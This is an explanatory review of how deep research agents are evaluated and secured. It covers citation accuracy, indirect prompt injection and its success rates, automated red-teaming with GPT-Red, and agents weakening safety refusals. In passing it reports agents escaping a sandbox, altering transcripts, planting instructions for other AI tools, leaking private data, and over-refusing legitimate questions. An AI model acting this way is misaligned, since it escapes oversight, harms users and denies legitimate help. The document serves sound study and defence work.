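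Angulo and colleagues argue that a test's creators cannot certify it as free of this kind of leak, because a leak depends on what the model did during a particular run. They want developers to report with each score which controls they used and whether anyone reviewed the transcripts. They do not count telling the model to avoid answer keys as a control, because that works only if the model obeys.

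Cutting off internet access is a stronger safeguard, but it can fail too. In July 2026, models taking a cybersecurity test escaped their sandbox and broke into outside systems. The developers had deliberately relaxed the models' safety settings for that test, so the incident does not show how often this would happen otherwise. Investigators also found that the transcripts had been altered, so Angulo and colleagues recommend monitoring the sandbox's boundary separately.

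## Factual errors and unsupported citations

A report can score well on a benchmark and still mislead its reader, because one wrong figure among a hundred correct ones barely changes the score. To judge a report's reliability, auditors have to check individual claims and the pages cited for them.

### How a report goes wrong

The crudest error is citing a page that doesn't exist. More often, the page exists but doesn't support the claim. OpenAI's launch example gave the share of Americans who regret losing a foreign language as the share who want to learn one. A claim can also be true but cite a weak source. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) found that when GPT-5.1 answered expert-written questions, 18% of its citations pointed to Reddit, where anyone can post.

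Checking citations one at a time misses some errors. A report may present the evidence for only one side of a dispute. It may leave out something important, as LongCat's labour-market report left out two required studies. Or it may state a guess as firmly as an established fact.

### Citation precision and recall

*Citation recall* is the share of a report's claims that their citations support. *Citation precision* is the share of citations that help to support their claims. *Wyvern* (2026), which describes a system for writing illustrated reports, defines them as

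$$\text{recall} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(c_i, R_i), \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{r \in R_i} f(c_i, R_i)\, g(c_i, r)}{\sum_{i} |R_i|}.$$

Here $f$ is 1 if the pages $R_i$ cited for claim $c_i$ together support it, and 0 otherwise. $g$ is 1 if page $r$ alone supports the claim, or if the claim would lose its support without $r$.

A hypothetical report has ten claims and 11 citations. Each of the first five claims has one citation, which supports it. The sixth has two citations that support it only in combination. The seventh has one citation that supports it and one that is irrelevant. The eighth and ninth each cite a page that doesn't support them, and the tenth has no citation. Seven of the ten claims are supported, so citation recall is 70%. Eight of the 11 citations help support a claim, so citation precision is 73%.

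Definitions vary between benchmarks. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), for example, also gives credit for partial support in its definition of precision. Neither measure tests whether a claim is true or whether the report leaves out material. Deleting the uncited tenth claim would raise recall to 78%, even though the report would then give the reader less information.

### Audits of links and citations

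Rao and colleagues checked about 23,000 links in saved answers from ten commercial systems to the 100 tasks in DeepResearch Bench. They counted a dead link as invented if the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy from any date. OpenAI's deep research agent invented 3.5% of its links, and Google's agent, based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, invented 13.3%. Google's reports averaged 113 links, about 15 of them invented. Both figures may be too high, because this method also counts real pages that the archive missed as invented.

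The paper concludes that research agents invent links at a higher rate than ordinary models with search, 10.7% against 4.8%. But Google's agent supplied almost three quarters of the agents' links, and OpenAI's agent had a lower rate than six of the eight ordinary models.

Dead links are fairly easy to fix. Rao and colleagues gave three models a small program that tests links and let them correct their answers to 435 questions. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, and to under 1% for the other two. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, ran the program but kept proposing links that had failed the test. A working link may still lead to a page that doesn't support the claim.

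*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) put 303 questions to nine configurations of search and research products in August 2025 and used a judge model to check each statement against each listed source. In GPT-5's deep research mode, 79% of citations supported their statements. The figures for research modes from You.com, Microsoft, Perplexity and Google ranged from 50% to 72%. On debate questions, such as why alternative energy cannot replace fossil fuels, the five research modes gave only one side in 55% to 95% of answers.

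The paper's figures for unsupported statements are less trustworthy. It reports that 97.5% of the relevant statements in Perplexity's reports had no support in any listed source. But the average report had about seven relevant statements and six citations, of which three or four were accurate. For both to be true, nearly all the accurate citations would have to belong to irrelevant statements, which is hard to believe. The judge's verdicts on support also agreed only moderately with people's (a correlation of 0.62).

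*Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (Zhan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) checked the claims that six agents made during their searches and in their final reports. The researchers chose 75 of the 100 test questions because two other agents had made the most errors on them, and made the other 25 unanswerable by changing a detail, such as a date.

| Agent | Claims with no support in any retrieved page (%) | Claims supported only by a page the agent did not cite (%) | Answerable questions correct (%) | Unanswerable questions rejected (%) |
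|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 11.0 | 11.0 | 12 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 14.6 | 7.5 | 28 | 28 |
| Perplexity | 9.8 | 12.2 | 16 | 32 |
| Qwen | 11.5 | 11.4 | 0 | 72 |
| Grok | 15.1 | 12.6 | 24 | 8 |
| Salesforce | 10.6 | 21.4 | 0 | 80 |

For four of the agents, the two kinds of unsupported claim add up to 22% or 23%. Ordinary questions would probably produce fewer errors. A claim with no support in the retrieved pages may still be true, because it may come from the model's training data.

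The last two columns cover 25 questions each, and Zhan and colleagues counted a question as correct if either of two runs got it right. The Qwen and Salesforce agents rejected most of the unanswerable questions but also failed every answerable one, so they probably just tended not to answer. OpenAI's agent was the most balanced, with seven of 25 right in each group.

### What human checkers found

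Journalists from 22 public broadcasters took part in the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study of how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answer questions about the news. According to a summary by the broadcasting association AIB, *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study*, 45% of answers had significant problems, 31% had serious sourcing problems and 20% had major inaccuracies. The study tested chat assistants, so the figures may not apply to agents that search for half an hour.

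Experts often disagree about such verdicts. In *NewsBench* (2026), agreement among news experts who checked the same claims was only 0.39, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AI judge in that study tended to reject claims that the experts accepted. If other judge models do the same, automated audits overstate the number of unsupported claims.

More recent models still exaggerate what their sources establish. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) asked six GPT-6 and Claude models whether anyone had already studied each of 40 research questions. The questions came from newly accepted papers, which Zyskind excluded from the search. The models said 43 times that an earlier paper fully or nearly answered the question, and 34 of these descriptions were wrong. The models rejected 31 of the 34 when they checked the papers separately, so they could usually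 recognise the error but had not done so while writing the answer.

### Asking the same question again

In *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, Pykälä and Kaski (2026) gave Google's research agent the same cybersecurity request ten times. They measured overlap as the number of items two reports share divided by the number that appear in either. The median overlap was 0.12 for names, such as those of people, organisations and products, and about 0.01 for links. Two typical reports, each with 162 names and 79 links, would share about 35 names and one or two links.

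A reader who asks for one report therefore sees only a small sample of what the agent might have written. The differences don't mean that any of the reports was wrong, since many pages may support the same point. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025), a guide for life scientists, also describes how repeated requests to tools from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI produced markedly different reports.

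Some of the variation comes from search engines. Shao and colleagues found that the same query returned noticeably different results within a short interval and diverged further after a week. To study the agent's own contribution, Zhai, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Stochasticity in Deep Research Agents*, used a search service designed to give consistent results. They ran an agent ten times on each of 20 questions, making its choices more random at one step at a time. With moderate randomness at the first step, two runs gave different answers 51% of the time on average, compared with 32% for the same randomness at the third step.

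They then tried two remedies on 20 harder questions. They required the agent to write its notes and reasoning in a fixed structure, and early in the search they limited it to queries that appeared in several independently written sets. Together, these changes cut the chance of two runs disagreeing from 62% to 38% and raised accuracy from 24% to 36%. The sample is small, but the gain in accuracy suggests that some of the original variation was due to error.

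### Settling on an answer too early

Early steps matter because an agent may adopt a hypothesis on thin evidence and then choose its later searches to fit. Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPREWIND*, try to prevent this with software that sits on top of an existing agent. It records the agent's sources, claims, hypotheses and plans as a graph. Before the agent accepts a conclusion, the software estimates the risk as

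$$\text{risk} = \frac{\kappa + \lambda + \gamma}{3}\,(1 - TC),$$

where $\kappa$ measures how far the conclusion would narrow the remaining hypotheses, $\lambda$ how much conflicting evidence it would push aside, and $\gamma$ how much work it would take to undo. $TC$ is the estimated chance that later steps would expose a mistake. If the first three are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 and $TC$ is 0.5, the risk is 0.3. If later steps are unlikely to expose a mistake and $TC$ is only 0.2, the risk is 0.48. With a limit of 0.35, the software would allow the conclusion in the first case and block it in the second. If later evidence contradicts an accepted conclusion, the software withdraws it along with the plans and draft text that depend on it.

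With GPT-4o as the agent, the share of accepted conclusions that later evidence overturned fell from 31.7% to 13.1%. When the agent started from the least plausible of five hypotheses, the share fell from 46.4% to 20.2%. The reports improved less. Across four models, the share of expected findings in the reports rose by an average of 3.6 percentage points, and the best result was 40.3%, with GPT-5.4.

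It is unclear how often early mistakes spread in this way. Zhan and colleagues found that for Gemini and OpenAI, more than 57% of the errors that led to further errors occurred in the first third of a search. But for every agent they could measure, fewer than 2% of planned actions were based on an earlier false claim. A more common problem may be that agents make less use of pages they find later, even when those pages are more relevant.

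### Snippets and summaries

An agent that relies on search snippets may misjudge a page before opening it. In *From Inertia to Objectivity*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 245 cases in which the snippets were clearly irrelevant and the agent should have searched again. Models made the wrong choice significantly more often when the history showed that they had written the query themselves than when the same results were presented as outside information. To correct this, the researchers added a separate model call that judges the results without seeing the agent's history, and another that checks each reasoning step in isolation before the agent answers. The full system performed better than the agent it was built on and used two thirds as many tokens.

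Most agents read summaries of pages and later condense their notes, so details from a page they open may not reach the report. In experiments by Zhai and colleagues, the facts in the reports varied much more between runs than the cited pages did (0.76 against 0.44, where 0 means identical). Runs apparently took different facts from similar pages, although the model that matched facts across reports may have missed some paraphrases.

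### Rewards for "not found"

The usual reward for short answers is zero for both a wrong answer and an honest "not found", so guessing can raise an agent's reward but never lower it. Search-R1++ even penalised giving no answer.

A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If a correct answer earns 1, "not found" earns 0 and a wrong answer earns $-\lambda$, a guess with probability $p$ of being right is worth $p - \lambda(1-p)$ on average. Guessing then pays only if

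$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda = 1$ the agent should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right, and with $\lambda = 0.25$ when it is more than 20% likely.

GRPO could reward giving up too strongly. Suppose $\lambda = 1$ and a group of eight attempts has two correct answers, three reports of "not found" and three wrong answers. Their advantages are $+1.44$, $+0.16$ and $-1.12$ respectively, which ranks them sensibly. But if seven attempts are wrong and one gives up, the one that gives up gets an advantage of $+2.65$. An agent that trains mostly on very hard questions could therefore learn to reject everything, as the Salesforce agent seemed to do.

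Synthetic training questions are part of the problem because developers build them backwards from an answer, so "not found" is never the right response. Unanswerable questions like those from Zhan and colleagues would let agents practise recognising when to stop, but they had to verify each question by hand.

### Teaching an agent how sure to be

An agent could instead answer and state how confident it is. Xu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *DualStake*, have it give a confidence $c$ between 0 and 1 after each search and again after its answer. Their reward treats the confidence as a bet:

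$$R = (2q - 1)\,\min\big(\max(c,\, 0.1),\, 0.9\big),$$

where $q$ is the answer's word-overlap score. A confidence of 0.8 earns 0.8 if the answer is right and costs 0.8 if it is wrong. Training applies this reward to the confidence after the last search and to the confidence after the answer, alongside the ordinary reward for correctness.

The table gives averages over eight question sets for a 7-billion-parameter model. *Calibration error* is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. *Separation* is the chance that a correct answer has higher confidence than a wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

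| Method | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 37.0 | 0.518 | 0.552 |
| GRPO, with confidence rescaled afterwards | 37.0 | 0.151 | 0.538 |
| RLCR, an earlier confidence reward | 36.7 | 0.188 | 0.682 |
| DualStake | 37.5 | 0.178 | 0.712 |

Rescaling gives the lowest calibration error but hardly helps a reader tell right answers from wrong ones. DualStake separates them better without losing accuracy. However, its reward can favour overstated confidence. If the agent is 60% likely to be right, stating a confidence of $c$ earns an average reward of $0.2c$, so its best choice is the upper limit, 0.9. RLCR includes a penalty for the squared gap between confidence and correctness, which is smallest on average when the agent states its true chance of being right. Xu and colleagues tested only short answers from a stored copy of Wikipedia. A long report would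 need a separate confidence for each important claim.

### Checking each claim

Developers can reward an agent during training for supporting each claim, as DR Tulu and *DEEPRUBRIC* do, or check the claims after the agent has written them. In a set of constructed questions, Zyskind found that separate checks by three models rejected 120 of 138 wrong descriptions of papers and kept 230 of 245 correct ones. In a report with 100 claims, 15 of them unsupported, a checker with the same error rates would leave about two unsupported claims and remove about five supported ones.

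The agent also has to use the results. Zyskind built new answers from a template that put the model's verdict first and then described the closest paper using the model's separate check. With GPT-6 Astra, the share of answers that clearly described an unstudied question as open rose from 8% to 95%. Telling models to state their verdict first raised the average across six models only from 52% to 63%, because the rest of the answer still exaggerated the earlier work.

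Even a perfect check of every claim against its source would miss accidental or planted errors in the source. It would also pass a one-sided report whose claims are all supported, and it cannot detect omissions, because there is no claim to check. Comparing several reports on the same question can reveal some omissions, but many reports may be needed. In Pykälä and Kaski's experiment, the tenth report still added new names in most categories at about the same rate as the earlier ones.

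## Manipulated web pages and hidden instructions

Some errors in a report come from web pages that someone has manipulated. A page may contain instructions meant for the agent, an attack called *indirect prompt injection*, or it may contain only false or slanted claims that the agent takes as evidence.

*Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes indirect injection as a mismatch of authority, in which the user makes a legitimate request but outside text, written by someone with no right to direct the agent, changes what the agent does. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), the attacker only needs to put text where the agent will read it and does not need access to the user's conversation.

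False content is harder to detect than hidden instructions, because a made-up claim about a hotel looks like any other claim. A filter can search for an instruction to an AI agent, which looks out of place on a page about hotels.

### Why research agents are exposed

A language model receives its developer's rules, the user's request and the text of every page it opens as one sequence of tokens, so it has to learn which parts to follow as instructions. A research agent can't avoid this problem by ignoring web pages, because it needs their content for its research.

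A web-research agent chooses its own pages, so the user cannot approve them in advance. Agents search most on obscure subjects, where a planted page may have little competition in search results.

Text from one page can affect every later step. When an agent summarizes its history, a planted claim may remain in the summary after the page is dropped, where it looks like one of the agent's own notes. A subagent can pass the claim to the lead agent in the same way.

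The risk also grows with the number of pages an agent opens. Suppose an agent opens 50 pages per request, one page in 10,000 contains an attack, and each attack works 1% of the time. Only one request in 20,000 would go wrong, but a service would still have 50 failures a day across a million daily requests.

### From a biased report to a data leak

The simplest harm is a biased conclusion. A company could publish comparisons that favor its own product, and an agent might repeat them with accurate citations.

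An agent with more tools can do more damage. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card* (July 2025) describes a product that combines deep research with a visual browser, a terminal and access to private sources such as Google Drive. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) warns that prompt injection is especially dangerous when a model can both read private data and act for the user.

Browsers normally stop one website from reading another's data, a rule called the same-origin policy. Darinor's *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent* (2026) reports a University of Washington test of seven browsers with built-in agents. In four of them, instructions injected into one page could make the agent fetch data from other sites.

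An agent can leak private material even if it can only search and open pages. Each query goes to a search company, and each web address the agent requests reaches the site's owner. An injection could therefore expose details from a private file by leading the agent to put them into a query or an address. The agent could also leak private details without any attack, for example by searching for a client's name together with an unannounced merger.

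OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how often agents disclosed data in workplace tasks with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. The rate was 14.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 4.3% for GPT-6 Astra. Instructions on when to ask the user for approval lowered Sol's rate to 8.8%, but Astra's was nearly unchanged at 4.5%. OpenAI designed these tasks to cause mistakes, so the rates in ordinary use are probably lower.

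### How often attacks succeed

The published test closest to web research is Anthropic's browser test, which has 129 environments containing attacks by professional testers. The attacker gets ten attempts in each. The results below are for models using extended thinking. *Auto mode* adds a filter on incoming tool results and a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls.

| Model | Successful attempts, no safeguards (%) | Scenarios with at least one success | Successful attempts, auto mode (%) |
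|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5 | 81 of 129 | 0.08 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7 | 71 of 129 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70 | 11 of 129 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93 | 9 of 129 | 0 |

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* calls the absence of successful attacks in 129 scenarios a big deal, but notes that OpenAI admitted the previous December that the problem may never be fully solved. The result depends on auto mode. With only 129 scenarios tested, the true share of such scenarios that an attacker could break might still be as high as 2%.

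More capable models are not always more resistant to hidden instructions. Without safeguards, Mythos 5 failed to resist them in the browser about 30 times as often as the smaller Sonnet 5. But Mythos 5 did better on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, which covers coding, computer use and other tools. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.6% of the time against Mythos 5 and 5.9% against Sonnet 5.

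On the same benchmark, attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 20.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. A single attempt against Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one of 15 would succeed about 38% of the time, so the successes must be concentrated in certain scenarios. On a newer and larger set of Gray Swan attacks, OpenAI reports 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% for Sol. Because Sol's score differs by seven points between the two sets, Astra's result can't be compared directly with Opus 5's.

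A low success rate per attempt can also hide many weak points. In Anthropic's coding test, only 0.56% of attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, but with 200 attempts per scenario, the attacker broke 13 of 40 scenarios at least once. The rate per attempt matters more when thousands of agents each visit a page once, while the rate per scenario matters more when an attacker keeps trying against one target. Anthropic notes that real attackers usually can't practise against the exact system or try hundreds of times unnoticed.

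Resistance to these attacks has improved quickly. VentureBeat reports that in a February 2026 test in which Claude Opus 4.6 controlled a computer through its screen, 17.8% of single attack attempts succeeded. After 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them, which would match 11 and 8 of 14 scenarios. In July, attackers with 200 attempts per scenario succeeded in only one of 14 scenarios against Opus 5. The two tests may not have used the same scenarios.

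Outside tests are less reassuring. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of long business tasks that PromptArmor published in November 2026, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider. PromptArmor sells security products and so benefits from finding weaknesses, though developers also benefit from reporting low rates. Open models are not clearly more vulnerable than closed ones. In the LivePI test, listed on Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total*, attacks succeeded 16.6% of the time against Kimi K2.5 and 27.8% against GLM-5, both open, while rates for closed models ranged from 10.7% for Opus 4.6 to 29.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

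### What the tests leave out

*IPI-proxy* (2026) points out that existing benchmarks usually put attacks on mock pages. Its tool inserts attacks into live pages as the agent retrieves them, which more closely resembles tampering with a site the agent trusts.

Gray Swan's benchmark counts harmful actions, such as deleting data or sending money, so an agent that reads a slanted page and writes a slanted report would pass. *SafeSearch* (2025) covers more of this risk because it tests whether search agents question unreliable results or trust them. Each test case uses the same unreliable website for every agent, which makes the comparison fair, but an attacker who tailored a page to one agent would probably succeed more often.

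### Training against an automated attacker

Developers can include attacks in reinforcement learning. The most detailed account is OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), which describes a model trained to attack other models. In each training scenario, GPT-Red controls one piece of outside text, such as a banner on a web page, the body of an email or the output of a tool. It earns a reward when it causes a valid failure. The defending models train at the same time and earn a reward for resisting the attack and completing the user's task. As they improve, GPT-Red has to find new attacks.

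OpenAI then used the finished attacker to generate injections for training GPT-5.6. It reports that this training did not reduce the model's normal capabilities or make it start refusing legitimate requests.

The reward for completing the task prevents the defender from becoming safe by ignoring every page. The reward for resisting the attack matters just as much. Suppose a search agent makes eight attempts at a question, and one of the pages contains an injection. Four attempts reach the right answer, but two of those also carry out the planted instruction. With a reward for correct answers alone, GRPO gives all four an advantage of $+1.0$, so it reinforces obeying the attacker. A safer reward would be

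$$R = [\text{answer correct}] \times [\text{planted instruction not carried out}],$$

where each bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The two safe, correct attempts now get $+1.73$, and the two that obeyed get $-0.58$, the same as a wrong answer. OpenAI has not published its formula, so this is only an illustration.

In a copy of a public red-teaming contest, with scenarios it had not trained on, GPT-Red found successful attacks against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. It also attacked a real AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it made the agent cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50 and cancel another customer's order.

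Models trained against an automated attacker may learn to resist that attacker better than they resist others. On OpenAI's GPT-Red tests, the success rate of indirect attacks fell from 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.21% for GPT-6 Astra, an 18-fold improvement. On Gray Swan's attacks, the improvement was only about threefold. Part of this difference arises because OpenAI's figure is a rate per attempt, while Gray Swan's covers 15 attempts.

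### Does ordinary search training help?

Nobody seems to have published a test of the same model's resistance to prompt injection before and after search training. The training could plausibly strengthen or weaken that resistance.

Search training might help agents resist planted instructions, because an agent that follows one often fails to answer the question and gets no reward. Practice with irrelevant and contradictory pages might also make it more critical. But rewarding correct answers doesn't discourage an agent from leaking data along the way. Most training pages aren't meant to deceive, and developers often add pages because they support the stored answer. An agent trained on them may learn to trust any page that matches all the clues.

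Resistance to false content probably also depends on what the model already knows. Agents often search to confirm an answer they remember, which may protect them from false pages about old facts but not from false pages about recent events.

### Filters, restrictions and judging sources

One defence is to mark untrusted text so that the model can tell it apart from instructions. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* lists Microsoft's version, called *spotlighting*, among several layers of protection. This makes attacks harder but doesn't rule them out, because the model may still follow instructions in the marked text.

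Software outside the model can enforce stricter rules. For example, the harness could label each text the agent reads as private or untrusted, and block any search that contains private text once the agent has read an untrusted page. This could stop leaks even if the injection succeeds. But a research agent needs names and leads from untrusted pages to decide what to search for next, so a rule that blocked all influence from those pages would also stop the research.

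Filters check tool results for attacks before the model acts on them. In Anthropic's coding test, the filters stopped about two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded against Opus 5. Against Opus 4.8, they stopped about 70% in coding but only 28% in computer use. Their effectiveness also depends heavily on their design. In Anthropic's earlier test of its browser extension, the original safeguards lowered the attacks' success rate against Opus 4.5 from 8.0% to 7.6%, while improved ones lowered it to 1.4%.

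Restricting tools limits the damage when other defences fail. OpenAI limits network access from the terminal in ChatGPT agent. Developers could also have one agent search the public web and then a second agent, without web access, combine its findings with private files. The first agent would have nothing private to leak, but it couldn't use the private files to choose better searches.

None of these measures prevents an agent from believing a false page. To avoid this, the agent has to judge sources, for example by considering who published a page, what they stand to gain and whether independent sources agree. Current rewards give it little practice at this, since a report that accurately quotes a planted page earns the full citation reward. One attacker can also publish several pages, so agreement between pages is useful only if they are independent.

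### Pages written by machines

Agents also leave material on the web that later agents may find. *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* describes shopping sites that turn search queries into permanent pages, even when no product matches. One example is a long query about an anonymous schoolchild's first blog post from October 2006, which reads like a BrowseComp question. Such a page preserves someone's guess in a form that looks like a search result, though it contains no evidence. Any private details in the query could also become public.

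Published agent-written reports are a bigger concern. Suppose an agent misreads a study and its user posts the report online. A later agent looking for a second source may find the report, count it as confirmation and cite both the study and the report. Developers who write rubrics from search results could then require answers to include the mistake. It is unclear how much of what agents read today was written by other agents, and readers often can't tell whether an agent wrote a page.

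Agents can also write text that influences other agents more directly. 凤凰网's *Anthropic、OpenAI安全测试翻车* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that agents took unauthorised actions outside the test in 10 of 122 runs during cybersecurity testing at the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026. Some planted instructions that other AI coding tools might follow, and some coordinated with one another through shared accounts and traces they had left online. These agents had hacking tasks, so the incident is weak evidence of how often research agents would do the same.

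OpenAI has since tested how models respond to such messages. An agent with a browsing task could reach a simulated message board, where planted posts encouraged it to disclose private information or approve improper access. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%. GPT-6 Astra engaged in 27% and never followed them. OpenAI repeatedly revised the test to provoke this behaviour, so Sol's rate would probably be lower on the ordinary web.

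## Harmful requests, weakened refusals and the profiling of people

Hostile web pages are one danger, and another is that some users want a research agent to help them cause harm. Developers train chat models to refuse such requests, but a model that refuses in a chat may comply when it works as a research agent.

### From a refusal to a report

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Research Agents Bring Deeper Harm*, sent 313 harmful requests from a public test called StrongREJECT to several open models directly, then to WebThinker, an open research agent, running on the same models. One request was for a way to mislead a doctor into prescribing a stimulant. QwQ-32B refused and gave a safety warning, but WebThinker, running on the same model, wrote a detailed report.

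The share of QwQ-32B's responses with no refusal phrase rose from 7% in chat to 49% in the agent. When a judge model classified each response as a refusal or not, the share of non-refusals rose from 0% to 42%. Across seven models, the judge classified at most 1% of chat responses as compliant, compared with 10% to 63% of agent responses, depending on the model.

The two measures often disagree. With Qwen2.5-72B, 77% of the agent's responses contained no refusal phrase, but the judge counted only 10% as compliant. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, although its direction is the same for every model. The survey *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026) argues that refusal is the wrong focus, because the harm of a report depends more on how well it combines scattered information into usable steps. Chen and colleagues also scored the responses for harmful detail but did not test whether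 the instructions would work.

### Roles and harmless-looking steps

Chen and colleagues propose two causes. One is that a research agent's harness gives the model professional roles, such as planner or writing assistant, which may make a harmful request look like ordinary work. Adding a role to the harmful question raised compliance from 10% to between 13% and 22%. When the model instead carried out tasks derived from the question, compliance reached 51% to 76%. But those tasks were worded differently and may have looked less harmful, so the role alone does not explain the larger increase.

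The other proposed cause is that a long investigation spreads the harm over many steps, none of which looks bad enough to refuse. To examine this, they trained two *linear probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. For an activation $\mathbf{x}$, a probe with weights $\mathbf{w}$ and offset $b$ gives the signed distance

$$d = \frac{\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} + b}{\lVert \mathbf{w} \rVert}.$$

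A positive $d$ on one probe means the model is inclined to refuse. The other probe separates harmful from harmless content. The probes classified about 90% of held-out examples correctly. While the agent searched, the harmfulness probe classified the material it gathered as neutral. By the writing stage, that probe clearly detected harm, but the refusal probe still detected no inclination to refuse.

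A further experiment added parts of the agent to QwQ-32B one at a time.

| Setup | Harmful requests answered (%) |
|---|---|
| Model alone | 7 |
| With a role | 16 |
| With a role and web access | 19 |
| With a role, web access and long examples | 23 |
| Full WebThinker process | 42 |

The multi-step process adds 19 points, about twice as much as the role. Web access adds little to compliance but makes the reports more harmful. Removing it from WebThinker lowered the score for harmful detail from 2.31 to 1.71.

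*Before Retrieval Begins* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) offers some independent support for the idea that harmless-looking steps can get past a model's refusals. It tested seven small open models by giving them a harmful request and the address of a relevant page. Replacing the harmful action with a neutral one changed how often the models opened the page by 19 percentage points on average, while replacing the harmful topic changed it by 8. A sub-task such as "find background on this substance" keeps the topic but drops the action, so it would probably pass more easily. The models also wrote a refusal in about a third of the cases in which they opened the page, so a refusal does not show that the agent did not open it.

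The evidence on the internal mechanism is weaker. When Chen and colleagues subtracted the refusal direction from the model's activations, the share of harmful requests it answered rose from 8% to 32%. This shows that the direction affects refusals, but not that roles or long investigations weaken refusals by changing it. The 8% starting rate also conflicts with the 42% in the table, which seems to come from the same agent.

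Most of these tests used open models in open harnesses. With GPT-5.4 inside WebThinker, the judge rated 10% of responses as compliant, and 51% when a program first rewrote the requests as academic questions. Chen and colleagues give only case studies for Google's commercial agent. Commercial products may have filters that WebThinker lacks.

### Tests that include commercial agents

Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *SciHazard*, put 2,400 hazardous science questions to 31 systems, along with 600 legitimate questions that use similar vocabulary. They scored the harm of each response as

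$$S = H \cdot R \cdot \frac{E+N}{8}.$$

$H$ is the hazard's severity, from 1 to 5, and $R$ is 0 if the system refuses and 1 if it does not. $E$ measures how usable the answer is, and $N$ measures how much it adds to what is easy to find publicly, both from 1 to 4. An answer to a highly hazardous question ($H=4$) scores 2 if it is usable ($E=3$) but adds little new information ($N=1$).

| Model and agent | Refused by the model (%) | Refused by the agent (%) | Model's mean harm | Agent's mean harm |
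|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, o3 Deep Research | 82.2 | 45.0 | 0.60 | 1.60 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini Deep Research | 58.0 | 63.1 | 0.97 | 1.86 |
| DeepSeek-R1, in WebThinker | 53.7 | 12.1 | 1.33 | 2.52 |
| o3-mini, in DeerFlow | 73.2 | 34.2 | 0.72 | 1.56 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, in WebThinker | 64.9 | 59.2 | 0.98 | 1.12 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, in DeerFlow | 64.9 | 52.5 | 0.98 | 0.66 |

OpenAI's agent is more dangerous than o3 mainly because it refuses less. The answers it did give were somewhat less harmful than o3's (2.93 against 3.37). It refused none of the legitimate questions, while o3 refused 16.8%, so it seems more willing to answer in general. The one safer combination, Qwen3.5 in DeerFlow, refused 88.3% of the legitimate questions, which would make it nearly useless for this kind of work.

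The Gemini row contains an error. Gemini Deep Research's answers scored 3.01 on average and it refused 63.1% of requests, so its overall mean should be about 1.11, not 1.86. Correcting this would lower the paper's headline figure, that research agents are 32.3% more harmful on average than ordinary models, to about 25%. Both figures are rough because the two groups contain different models.

### Does search training erode refusals?

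A harness can weaken a model's refusals without changing the model. Reinforcement learning could weaken them further, because the usual reward gives credit for finding the answer and none for refusing to search.

Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, trained Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 32 billion parameters on ordinary factual questions, then tested them on harmful requests. The training appeared to change little. The trained Qwen model scored 92.5 out of 100 for refusal, compared with 91.8 before training, and it often turned a harmful request into a harmless search. When asked how to launder money, for example, it looked up the legal consequences.

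The difference appeared when a short prompt made the model search before it could refuse. The trained models then made a series of harmful searches, while the original models more often searched safely and stopped. Query-safety scores fell by up to 69.6%, and refusal scores by up to 23.8%. This is probably because RL rewards queries that closely match the question, since these tend to find the answer. Refusals learned earlier still work if they come before any search, but the model's search habits no longer reinforce them. Even without the prompt, the trained Llama model made harmful queries for 57.1% of requests when it searched the web.

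Two other papers, *SafeSearch* and *COMPASS* (Shen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), compared models before and after search RL on three sets of harmful requests, including StrongREJECT. This *SafeSearch* describes a training method and is unrelated to the unreliable-website test of the same name. The table gives the average percentage of harmful answers.

| Agent | *SafeSearch*, Qwen 7B | *COMPASS*, Qwen 7B | *COMPASS*, Llama 8B |
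|---|---|---|---|
| Model without search | 37.4 | 45.9 | 19.1 |
| Search agent, no further training | 46.8 | 52.1 | 27.3 |
| After search RL with PPO | 52.0 | – | – |
| After search RL with GRPO | 40.6 | – | – |
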